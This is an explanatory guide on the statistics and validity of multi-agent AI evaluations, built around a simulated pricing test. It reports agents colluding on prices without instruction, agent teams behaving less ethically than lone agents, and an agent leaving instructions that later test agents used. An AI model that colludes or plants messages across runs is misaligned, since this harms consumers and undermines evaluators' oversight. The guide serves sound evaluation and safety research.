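# How to validate and compare evaluations of interacting AI agents

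## What a multi-agent evaluation measures

A multi-agent evaluation measures what several AI agents do together in a shared setting. Developers run such tests to learn whether a team of agents can build software or draft a business plan. Safety researchers run them to look for failures that take more than one agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Multi-agent evaluation results are harder to interpret than a score on a fixed list of questions because each agent's behaviour depends on what the others have just done. A small change to one agent, or to what the agents can see of one another, may alter the behaviour of all of them.

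An *agent* here is a language model or other learned policy that observes and acts in a loop. The *harness* is the software around the model that runs the loop, calls tools and manages memory. An agent's *co-players* are the other agents it interacts with. The *configuration* is everything the evaluator fixes beforehand (models, prompts, harness, number of agents, who can message whom, turn order, tools, budget). A *run* is one complete execution from a fresh start.

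### A pricing test

An evaluator might test whether agents collude by having four of them sell similar products in a simulated market for twenty rounds. In each round, all four set their prices simultaneously. The simulator calculates how many customers buy from each seller, and the harness then shows every agent the four prices and its own sales and profit. The evaluator prompts each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation, and the agents cannot send messages.

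In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of language-model agents set prices in competition with each other. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

To say that a price is high, the evaluator needs benchmarks. Let each unit cost 1.00 to make, and let seller i's share of the potential customers be

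e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ (1 + Σⱼ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)),

where pᵢ is seller i's price, the sum runs over all four sellers and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. The competitive benchmark is then about 1.33: if everyone charges that, no seller can earn more in a single round by changing its own price alone (economists call this a Nash equilibrium). A single owner of all four firms would charge about 2.05. A simple index places any average price between the two: (average price − 1.33) ÷ (2.05 − 1.33), which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly.

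Suppose the evaluator completes three batches of twenty runs and averages the prices of the last five rounds.

| Batch | Sellers | What each seller sees | Average price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four copies of model X | All four prices | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| B | One copy of X, three other models | All four prices | 1.40 | 0.10 |
| C | Four copies of X | Only its own price, sales and profit | 1.51 | 0.25 |

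### Disposition, team, rule or population

If a marketplace hosts exactly the four sellers in batch A, its operator needs only the first row and can ignore batch B. This *team* sets prices halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

The developer of model X instead wants to know the model's *disposition*, meaning how X tends to set prices regardless of whom it meets. Batch A cannot show this because X met only copies of itself. Batch B is ambiguous too, because X may have no strong tendency towards high prices, or its three low-priced rivals may have pushed its prices down. The developer has to look at X's own prices and vary the co-players, using unfamiliar models, scripted sellers that never cut prices, and scripted sellers that always undercut.

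An evaluation's result can depend heavily on whether agents are tested with the partners they trained with. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained pairs of pricing agents by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method far simpler than a language model. A similar index averaged 0.669 within the original pairs, but fell to 0.134 when they froze the agents and matched them with strangers from other training runs. Most of the high pricing therefore depended on the pairing rather than on either agent alone.

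If the marketplace operator is considering hiding rivals' prices, the evaluation has to measure the effect of a *rule*. This effect is the difference between batches A and C, so it can't be measured from batch A alone. With these sellers, visible prices add 0.18. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared rules in this way and found that simulated damages for overcharging lowered prices more than a written warning in the prompt did, and that an additional active seller lowered them most. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that turn order, visibility and access to memory are design choices, and so a proper subject for safety work in their own right.

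A competition authority would care about the *population*, meaning all the markets in which such agents will meet. If one market in ten resembles batch A and nine resemble batch B, the average price is 0.1 × 1.69 + 0.9 × 1.40 = 1.43, an index of about 0.14. If the proportions are reversed, the index is 0.46. Both calculations use the same prices from the table and differ only in the assumption about which agents meet each other. Group size also matters. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports prices 22% above the competitive level with two patient language-model sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. The four-seller result would be misleading if applied to markets with three or five sellers.

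Evaluators can study the same models at more than one of these levels. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and Leibo (2026) first record how a model's strategies respond to every history of opponents' play. They then let mixtures of those strategies play each other, and finally let the more profitable ones spread by imitation. The make-up of the population is one of the results of that last analysis.

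### Why tests of single agents do not settle the matter

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." In a toy example, a seller always charges the lowest price anyone charged in the previous round. Tested alone against a scripted rival, it looks harmless because it matches price cuts and never initiates an increase. But four copies that open at the monopoly price of 2.05 stay there for all twenty rounds, while four that open at the competitive price of 1.33 stay at that price. The policy is the same in both groups, so the price depends on the group and its starting point.

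Language models show the same thing in a less artificial setting. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had agents meet in pairs and rewarded them for choosing the same word out of two. Groups sometimes exaggerated a preference their agents already had. Groups of initially neutral agents sometimes settled on one word far more often than the other, and some groups settled on the word their agents had initially disfavoured.

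Outside very small games, running a group of agents is easier than predicting its behavior from its members. Enough knowledge of the members should predict the group, since it consists of nothing else, and in that word game it did. Flint and colleagues recorded a model's choice probabilities for every possible state of its memory, simulated populations from the resulting table and got close agreement with direct runs. But an ordinary single-agent test does not sample the situations that only co-players create, and in larger games there are too many to list. If each of the four sellers may choose among 15 prices, one round has 15⁴ = 50,625 possible outcomes and two rounds have more than 2.5 billion.

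There is no standard correction for estimating a team's score from a single agent's. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than the same model working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then found that the size of this gap followed no clear trend across models. One model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

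Single-agent tests are still useful for screening models. Keppo and colleagues first checked that a lone agent could find the monopoly price, and Garra dropped a model that failed such a check. If a seller cannot price sensibly without rivals, its prices among rivals are weak evidence about collusion.

### Where the tested system ends

Testing a group of agents requires deciding what belongs to the group. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) calls this choice non-trivial, partly because agents and the links between them may change during deployment. The paper defines a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message or a shared file.

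The system being evaluated in the pricing test clearly includes the four models, and it should also include the agents' notes to themselves. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices, so a harness that drops the notes changes the seller being tested. Whether to include other parts is less obvious. A real shop might have a manager who overrides strange prices, and a real marketplace might rank cheaper offers higher. An evaluator may leave both out, but the conclusion then covers only unsupervised sellers in a market without price rankings. No boundary is correct for every purpose, so the evaluator has to choose one that includes whatever could plausibly change the answer, and report that choice.

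### Reliability and three kinds of validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Suppose the evaluator repeats batch A with nothing changed and the average is 1.45 instead of 1.69. This could easily happen, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and one early price cut can lower the result of a whole run. The apparent effect of hiding prices, a drop from 1.69 to 1.51, would then be smaller than the difference between two batches with the same setup.

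*Construct validity* is whether a score measures the property it is named after. A test can return 1.69 every time and still mislead because it lacks this validity. Construct validity is hard to establish for "collusion", which researchers define differently. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes a definition by the economist Joseph Harrington, who limits the word to strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for leaving. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition that includes any case where learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without humans designing them to do so.

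The index of 0.50 provides most of the evidence needed to show collusion under the broad definition, but not under Harrington's. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) presents a model that rules out every channel for collusion, yet prices still repeatedly rise to collusive levels. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) describes another innocent-looking route to high prices, in which one seller prices non-competitively and the other competes.

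To test for collusion, researchers usually also force one seller to cut its price for a round and watch whether its rival retaliates. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced that pattern, then found that a forced price *increase* set off the same response. They also calculated that an agent would have gained 17.5% on average by making the best possible departure from the high price, so the supposed punishment did not deter it. Keppo and colleagues answer that consumers lose from high prices whatever produces them. That is a good reason to measure prices, but also a reason to report the finding as "prices above the competitive level" and use the word "collusion" only when there is evidence about strategy.

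*Internal validity* concerns whether the evaluator's change caused the difference in results. Suppose the evaluator ran batch A in March and batch C in June, and the provider updated model X in between. The update might then have caused the drop in price. Or perhaps hiding rivals' prices also made the prompt much shorter, and the model handles short prompts differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials with human participants, lists two threats to internal validity that are relevant here: model updates during a study, and interference, where one participant's treatment affects another's outcome. Its advice to pin the model version applies equally to the pricing test.

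*External validity* is whether a finding holds outside the conditions that produced it. A real market may have fifty sellers, each stocking thousands of products and trading for years. Twenty rounds may be too few for high prices to develop. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, three sellers took noticeably longer to converge than two. If the agents know that round twenty is the last, they also have a reason to undercut near the end, which a shop with no planned closing date does not have. The error could therefore go in either direction, and repeating the same test will not show which.

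### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

*Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), defines three terms for obtaining a result again. *Repeatability* means that a team can obtain its own result again using its own set-up. *Reproducibility* means that an independent team can obtain the result using the original team's materials, such as code and prompts. *Replicability* means that an independent team can obtain it using materials it has developed itself. Older computing papers may use the last two terms the other way round, because ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped their meanings to match other sciences.

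In the pricing test, the evaluator repeats the evaluation by running batch A again a week later. Another laboratory reproduces it by downloading and running the original simulator and prompts, and replicates it by writing its own market simulator from the published description. Successful replication shows more, because a bug in the original simulator would still be present in a repetition or reproduction.

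Agents fit these categories imperfectly. Garra kept Fish and colleagues' market and prompts but replaced GPT-4 with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Garra calls this a reproduction, though the model is the main part of the apparatus. As in the original study, a prompt that stressed profitability led to higher prices than one that mentioned undercutting. But with the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive benchmark, whereas Fish and colleagues had found prices above it. Whether the finding held up depends on which claim is meant, so an evaluator should say in advance what would count as the same result.

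Even repeatability can be lost without anyone making a mistake, because the original team can no longer run its own test once a provider withdraws the hosted model it used. Keppo and colleagues chose a model with public weights so that others could run their test.

### Kinds of evidence

No single method covers all of this. Statistical theory shows what conclusions a set of runs can support. For example, the eighty prices from one run of the pricing test are not eighty independent observations. Game theory supplies benchmarks such as the 1.33 and shows when an agent's score depends on which opponents it happened to face. Repeated runs of an unchanged configuration measure reliability. Controlled experiments that change one element at a time, such as a prompt, a co-player or a visibility rule, can establish what causes a result, but only within the test.

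Learning whether a simulated market resembles a real one requires comparing the two. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals, asks for reproducible testbeds that come with an account of when their conclusions should not be trusted. In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues recommend moving in stages from simulation to an isolated sandbox, a limited pilot and then monitored deployment, and investigating any disagreement between stages before going on. Observing live systems can reveal behaviour that no evaluator thought to test for, but it seldom isolates a cause. Reviews of published evaluations count how often researchers report their configurations, runs and checks. They can expose weak reporting practices across a field, but they do not show whether any particular result is true.

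## Statistics when agents in a run affect one another

If a seller in the pricing test starts a price war in round three, most later prices in that run will be low. A formula that treats the run's 80 prices as unrelated will give far too small a margin of error. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this mistake *pseudoreplication*. Its example is a simulated wireless network that sends a million data packets in one run, which amounts to "one experimental unit, observed a million times." By default, the guide recommends summarising each run as a single number and calculating the statistics from those numbers.

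### Interference

Standard methods for estimating a treatment's effect assume that one unit's outcome never depends on what happens to another. Statisticians call this assumption no *interference*, or the stable unit treatment value assumption. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026) develops a method for cases where it fails because people and AI agents influence one another through an unknown network.

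Interference can make comparing agents within a run misleading. Suppose four sellers share 100 customers and normally get 25 each. The evaluator gives two of them a new sales prompt, and those two now attract 30 customers each while the others get 20 each. If all four sellers used the prompt, they would each get 25 again, so the difference of 10 customers doesn't show how much sellers would gain if everyone adopted it. To measure that, the evaluator has to give the prompt to every seller in some runs and to no seller in others.

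Interaction can make agents in the same run more or less alike than agents from different runs. Either way, the agents are no longer separate *replicates*, meaning observations independent enough to count as separate evidence. A new run of the same configuration normally counts as a replicate.

### The design effect

Suppose each agent's outcome has variance σ², and any two agents in the same run have correlation ρ, the *intraclass correlation*. The variance of the average over m agents combines m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, all divided by m²:

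Var(run average) = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in square brackets, called the *design effect*, is the factor by which correlation within runs multiplies the variance of an estimated mean. Leslie Kish introduced it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026). If runs contain different numbers of agents, replacing m with the average number is a reasonable approximation.

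With 10 runs of 8 agents and a within-run correlation of ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5. The 80 agents therefore provide about as much information as 80 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 18 independent ones, and the standard error is √4.5 ≈ 2.1 times the value calculated as if all 80 were independent. Even a ρ of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size from 80 to about 47.

Correlation can also be negative, most obviously when agents compete for a fixed total. If eight agents divide 100 tasks among themselves, each extra task for one agent leaves one fewer for the others. The run average is always 12.5, so its variance is zero. With equally correlated agents, that variance is proportional to 1 + 7ρ, so ρ must be −1/7, the lowest value possible for eight agents. The average has no sampling error, but it is useless because the rules fix it in advance. A better outcome to measure is one the rules leave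 open, such as how unequally the agents divide the work.

The design effect applies to averages over whole runs. The difference between two agents in the same run has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a positive correlation ρ makes this comparison *more* precise. Dividing every sample size by the same design effect would therefore be wrong.

### Redundancy among agents

The same calculation shows how much extra evidence a team of agents provides about one question. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured agreement in debating teams of up to 30 copies of a model and converted it into an effective team size, N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]. If ρ stays constant as the team grows, the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ.

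On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B had an effective team size of about 1.2 agents. Agreement was already about 0.97 before the agents exchanged any answers, so debate was not the main cause. Debate had a much larger effect on mathematics problems with free-form answers, where agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78. The effective team size there levelled off near 1.8, compared with about 6 when agents reconsidered only their own answers. Mixing different models lowered the correlation. These figures mostly measure diversity of answers, so a team that unanimously gives the right answer also has a small effective size.

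Repeated sampling from one model can be almost as redundant. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. A model that misjudges an item once is likely to misjudge it again, even though, as here, the ratings do not influence one another.

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) paired every group discussion with a solo version to separate what a model does alone from what the group adds. Twenty-five agents with assigned roles and opinions discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. In the solo version, each agent saw only its own earlier replies. A separate model scored every reply from strongly against to strongly for.

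In 98 of 108 runs, groups ended with less varied opinions than the same agents did alone. Solo agents lost 44% of their variance on average, while groups lost 70% to 86%, depending on the network. In 53 group runs, every agent with an opinion finished on the same side, although the two sides had started equal. Three prompting strategies preserved more variance in most runs, but none prevented the loss.

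Five agents that agree after a discussion may provide little more evidence than one, which is a problem for safety proposals that use several agents as independent checks. Most of the groups' loss of independence had occurred by round two, and Fadel and colleagues sensibly recommend collecting judgments before agents read one another's. Their study used models of only 7 to 8 billion parameters and questions without correct answers. It showed that independence erodes but did not test whether this leads an oversight panel to make worse decisions.

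### An experiment with cloned agents

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) asked in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* whether conversation changes identical agents in ways unrelated to the topic under discussion. Each run contained eight copies of Qwen3-122B with the same system prompt and sampling settings. The agents initially differed only in which of two private briefs they received, and each brief went to four agents.

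In one scenario, Greenfield, the agents had to divide a $10 million community grant among five purposes. In the other, Riverton, they divided a $5 million budget for introducing AI at a manufacturing firm. The agents were split into two groups that never talked to each other. For 30 rounds, they held six-turn conversations in pairs within their own group.

Before and after, each agent completed the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. Zheng and colleagues added up the absolute changes in each agent's five trait scores to get a "drift" between 0 and 20, then averaged the drift over the eight agents to get one number per run.

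The interaction runs had two controls. Brief-only agents received the same briefs but did not converse. Solo agents received the same briefs and then wrote private reasoning for 30 rounds without a partner, using as many model calls as the interacting agents.

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Mean drift, Greenfield | Mean drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 8 | 1.680 | 1.625 |
| Solo writing | 5 | 1.450 | 1.425 |
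| Brief only | 5 | 0.762 | 0.713 |

Interacting agents drifted more than brief-only agents, by 0.917 in Greenfield (exact p = 0.0008) and 0.912 in Riverton (exact p = 0.0039), or about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. When the team repeated the questionnaire with random sampling turned off, brief-only agents gave identical answers both times, while interacting agents still drifted by 1.227 and 1.094.

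The evidence that *social* interaction caused the shift is much weaker. Writing alone raised drift by 0.688 in Greenfield and 0.713 in Riverton, which is 75% and 78% of the full effect. Having a partner added only 0.230 (p = 0.143) and 0.200 (p = 0.392), neither statistically significant. With eight runs against five, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The team also ran the solo condition later and on a different server configuration. The safest reading is that 30 rounds of further text generation change a model's answers, and that conversation may change them somewhat more.

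Among other models tested in the same eight-against-five design, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Seed-2.0-mini shifted clearly in both scenarios, Llama-4-Scout shifted clearly in one, and GPT-4.1-mini barely shifted. Results for GLM-4.7-Flash were uninformative because its answers changed almost as much as random ones when the same prompt was repeated.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population counts as one replicate. The change in average drift does not establish this, because eight agents could all drift further while their individual drifts remained uncorrelated. The intraclass correlation is direct evidence, and their estimates of it were lower with interaction (−0.079 and 0.034) than without it (0.129 and 0.043). The largest design effect they report, 1.91, therefore comes from agents that never communicated, and is probably noise because there were only five runs.

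Their recommendation is still sound because analyzing run averages is valid for any ρ. Analyzing individual agents is valid only if ρ is close to zero, and five or eight runs are too few to establish that.

### Choosing the unit and the method

The right experimental unit depends on the claim. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) defines this unit as the smallest thing a researcher independently samples or manipulates. The unit is the run for a claim about one configuration of the pricing test, but the model for a claim about language models in general. A thousand runs with three models therefore provide only three units for the general claim.

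Memory can change the unit too. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had teams of four play a series of escape games in which each agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's work. Chen treated each game as a unit when agents forgot everything between games, but treated the whole series as a unit when they carried a summary forward, because one game could then affect the next.

When the run is the unit of analysis, a *permutation test* is usually the best choice for a small experiment that assigns whole runs to conditions. The evaluator averages the outcome within each run and calculates the difference between conditions, then repeats the calculation for every possible way of assigning the condition labels to the runs. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, there are 1,287 ways to divide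 13 runs into groups of eight and five. In Greenfield, only the actual division gave so large a difference, so the reported p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In Riverton, five divisions did, which gives 0.0039. The test doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution, but it does require that the labels would be interchangeable if the treatment had no effect, which random assignment of runs ensures.

A *mixed model* keeps the individual agents in the analysis and adds a term for the run they belong to:

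yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here yᵢⱼ is the outcome of agent j in run i, xᵢ is the run's condition, uᵢ is the effect shared by the agents in that run, and εᵢⱼ is the remaining variation. The intraclass correlation is the variance of u divided by the sum of the variances of u and ε. Mixed models are suitable when runs contain different numbers of agents, agents have distinct roles, or the same tasks recur across runs. Lin suggests at least about 20 clusters for a stable estimate, and notes that averaging the outcomes within each cluster gives an equivalent result if all clusters are the same size.

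This simple form of the model cannot represent a negative ρ, because it defines ρ as a share of variance, which is never below zero. It also does not remove interference. If two sellers in a market get a new prompt and two do not, a mixed model will still estimate the misleading 10-customer difference.

A *cluster bootstrap* draws whole runs at random with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to obtain a range. It is convenient for medians, ratios and other quantities without a simple formula for their error. With few runs, the range is too narrow. For an average over five runs, it is typically about 63% as wide as the interval from a standard t-test. Lin recommends it as a check on other analyses, not as a fix for small samples.

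Chen used this method with five to ten runs per condition. The small number of runs probably makes little difference for the models whose checking fell most. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3 once a teammate had proved reliable. The method is less convincing for borderline cases such as GPT-5.4-mini, whose range excludes zero in the paper's results but includes zero in its statistical appendix.

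### What a handful of runs can show

The lowest p-value a permutation test can give depends only on the number of runs. With three runs in each of two conditions, there are 20 ways to assign the labels. If all three treated runs score higher than all three controls, a two-sided test still gives p = 2/20 = 0.10, because it also counts the reverse assignment, which is equally extreme.

The last column below applies a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons to limit false positives.

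| Runs per condition | Possible assignments | Lowest two-sided p | Lowest p after correcting for 15 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 | 0.032 |

Three runs per condition is not unusual. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), for example, used three by default, with groups of three models talking for 200 rounds in each run. Such a study can describe each run in great detail, but a run-level permutation test comparing two conditions cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

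When agents in a run affect one another, treating each agent as an independent observation can overstate the evidence. Zheng and colleagues also repeated their experiment without the software that extracted memories from conversations, using three interaction runs and three controls. For Greenfield, an agent-level test gave p = 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, while the run-level test gave p = 0.10, the lowest value possible with so few runs. They rightly call this result exploratory.

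*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (De Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) was limited by having only five runs per condition. The study simulated 80 agents on a network while a language model wrote policies to influence them. An equation, not a language model, set each agent's probability of cooperating. The study compared unrestricted influence, a filter that blocked forbidden policies, and a "governed" system that also penalised manipulation and reduced the agents' exposure. Its main score multiplied cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness.

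Across five random seeds, the governed system averaged 0.737 on this score and the unrestricted one 0.650. Every governed run scored higher than every unrestricted run on the main score, autonomy, integrity and fairness. A rank test therefore gave p = 0.0079 for all four measures, the lowest value possible with five runs per system. The study made 15 comparisons, so the corrected threshold was 0.05 ÷ 15 = 0.0033, and no comparison met it. The differences ranged from 4.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, but with so few runs, no difference could have met the threshold, however large.

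Adding one more seed per condition, or naming a single main comparison in advance, which is close to what Lin recommends, would have made a significant result possible. A t-test has no such lower limit on its p-value, and a difference of 4.9 standard deviations would give a p-value of about 0.0015 at worst, which is significant. But the t-test assumes that run averages are roughly normally distributed, and five runs are too few to check that.

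The failed correction is therefore weak evidence against the effect. The simulation's design is a better reason for caution. Its formula for autonomy subtracts an amount that rises with exposure, and the governed system multiplies every exposure by 0.70. Much of the governed system's advantage follows from these equations, so it would be surprising if different seeds gave conflicting results.

### Planning the runs

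An evaluator can estimate before starting how small an effect the test could detect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, gives a formula for the smallest true effect that an experiment would detect 80% of the time:

(t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × s ÷ √n.

Here n is the number of independent differences, s is their standard deviation, and the t values come from a standard table with n − 1 degrees of freedom. In the pricing test, hiding rivals' prices lowered the collusion index by 0.25. If a pilot finds that the difference between matched runs has a standard deviation of 0.3, ten pairs could detect an effect of about 0.30, which is too large to reliably catch a drop of 0.25, while fourteen pairs could detect about 0.24.

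#### More runs or more agents

For n runs of m agents, the effective sample size is nm ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between outcomes of agents in the same run. As m grows, this approaches n/ρ. With 10 runs and ρ = 0.5, going from 8 to 80 agents per run raises the effective sample size only from about 18 to just under 20. Doubling the number of runs while keeping 8 agents in each raises it to about 36.

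When observations in a run are correlated, one run may not provide a large enough effective sample, however many observations it contains. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the number of observations needed from one cluster (here, a run) for an effective sample of n₀ as n₀(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − n₀ρ), where ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. With ρ = 0.05, an effective sample of 10 takes 19 observations, but no number of observations is enough for 20.

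Adding agents also changes what is being tested. Keppo and colleagues found very different prices with three, four and five sellers, so an evaluator studying four-seller markets should keep four sellers and do more runs.

#### Common random seeds

Starting both conditions from the same random seed can remove some noise from the comparison. For example, the evaluator might give the visible-price and hidden-price runs the same opening prices and sequence of customer demand. If paired runs have correlation r and each condition has variance σ², the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − r). An r of 0.5 halves the variance, the same reduction as doubling the number of runs. But r may be much lower, because a seed that controls the simulator may not control what a hosted model writes, and runs can diverge after the first different action.

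Fadel and colleagues went further by generating the first round once and reusing it for the solo version and all three networks, so every difference between those conditions arose from round two onwards. However, their 36 combinations of model, topic and seed used only three seeds, and combinations with the same seed shared their starting opinions and networks. They acknowledge that their tests show consistency across these combinations and do not support wider generalisation.

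Pairing also raises the lowest p-value a permutation test can produce, because the test can only swap labels within each pair. With n pairs, the lowest two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. A result needs at least ten pairs to stay significant at 0.05 after a correction for 15 comparisons. De Curtò and de Zarzà used the same five seeds in every condition, so a paired permutation test of their results could not have reached 0.05 even without a correction.

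#### Rotating seats

Agents may respond to a co-player's position in a list as well as to its behaviour. In Chen's game, agents without memory of earlier games started by checking the first or second puzzle. GPT-5.1 aimed only 7% of its checks at the fourth puzzle, which the unreliable teammate always held, compared with 25% if checks were spread evenly. To account for this, Chen compared each model with its own behaviour in the same layout, which removes the effect of any constant preference for particular positions.

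Rotating the seats is a more direct solution. With four sellers, four runs can place each seller once in every seat, so planning runs in multiples of four keeps the seats balanced. A simple rotation always has each seller acting after the same neighbour, so if turn order matters, it is better to shuffle the whole order at random.

#### When nothing happens

An evaluator may look for a rare failure and not see it in any of n independent runs. If the failure has probability p in each run, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

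After 20 clean runs, a failure rate as high as about 14% is therefore still plausible (the shortcut gives 15%). Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 clean runs. If each of the 20 runs has eight agents, counting them as 160 observations is valid only if the agents fail independently, in which case the bound falls below 2%. The bound also covers only the tested configuration and failures that the scoring can detect.

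### When runs are linked

All of these calculations treat runs as independent, but giving a run a new number does not make it independent. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) showed this in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* by replaying fixed tool calls without a language model. One run asked a service to store a value, sometimes after a short delay, and a second run then stored its own value in the same place. In all 150 of the 200 pairs that had a delay, the first run's late write replaced the second run's value. This happened in none of the 200 pairs when the runs used separate storage, or when the evaluator waited for the first run's write to finish, restored the service and checked it. Casheekar and Tangirala built the delays into the test, so these counts do not measure how common contamination is.

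Memory and messages can link runs in the same way. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a UK AI Security Institute report of a case in which an agent left behind instructions that agents in later test samples found and used. Shared servers can also link runs. If a provider is overloaded for an hour, agents in every run during that hour may time out. Chen screened out runs with provider errors or an unusual number of turns on which agents passed by default. Running the conditions in a random, interleaved order also helps, because an overload then affects all of them instead of just one.

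Casheekar and Tangirala propose counting runs separately only after the evaluator has blocked every relevant route between them or shown that the route cannot affect the result. Otherwise, the evaluator should model the connection or treat the linked runs as one larger unit. Combining runs this way can leave few independent units. Suppose 20 runs shared a memory store in batches of five, and none showed the failure. With only four independent batches, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 53% of such batches would show the failure. If all 20 runs shared one store, there is a single replicate and no way to estimate the variation between replicates.

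Grouping runs corrects the sample size but does not remove the contamination. In the replay experiment, grouping turned 400 runs into 200 pairs, and the first run still overwrote the second in 150 of them. To measure how agents perform from a fresh start, the evaluator needs isolation or a verified reset. If the agents are supposed to remember earlier tasks, the evaluator should keep the memory and repeat the whole sequence from the beginning.

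## Rating agents whose scores depend on the other players

With enough independent runs, an evaluator can measure precisely how one agent does against another, but turning those results into a rating for each agent is harder because each result depends on both agents. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) had the language model Qwen3-30B play Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with hidden hands. The model won 10.5% of its games against 20 agents trained for the game, 50% against a player that moved at random and 74% against a simple rule-based bot. Its overall win rate depends on which opponents are chosen and how they are weighted. The average is 15% if all 22 opponents count equally, but 45% if the three kinds of opponent do.

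### Elo and cycles

Many leaderboards use the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each agent i has a rating rᵢ, and the predicted chance that i beats j is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After each match, the system changes both ratings by a constant, often 16 or 32 points, times the difference between the actual and predicted results. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that the ratings are stable when every agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

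Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If all three play equally often, each wins half its games. Elo gives them the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every match, when the true chances are 70% and 30%.

Now suppose someone enters extra copies of C. The copies split their games with each other evenly, and every entrant still plays every other equally often. Solving for the stable ratings gives:

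| Copies of C | A's rating | B's rating | C's rating | Predicted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 | 50% |
| 2 | 1465 | 1535 | 1500 | 40% |
| 10 | 1391 | 1609 | 1500 | 22% |

No agent has changed, and A still beats B 70% of the time. B's rating rises because B meets more opponents it usually beats, and A's falls because A meets more opponents it usually loses to. A developer could exploit this by entering many versions of a model that its main product beats.

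Cycles occur in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues describe one among two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. The version built on a value network beat the one built on a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Among the 20 best agents in Ananda Kumar's card game, 15% of trios formed a cycle. Some of those cycles may be noise, because many of the agents were closely matched and, if coin flips decided every pairing, 25% of trios would form a cycle.

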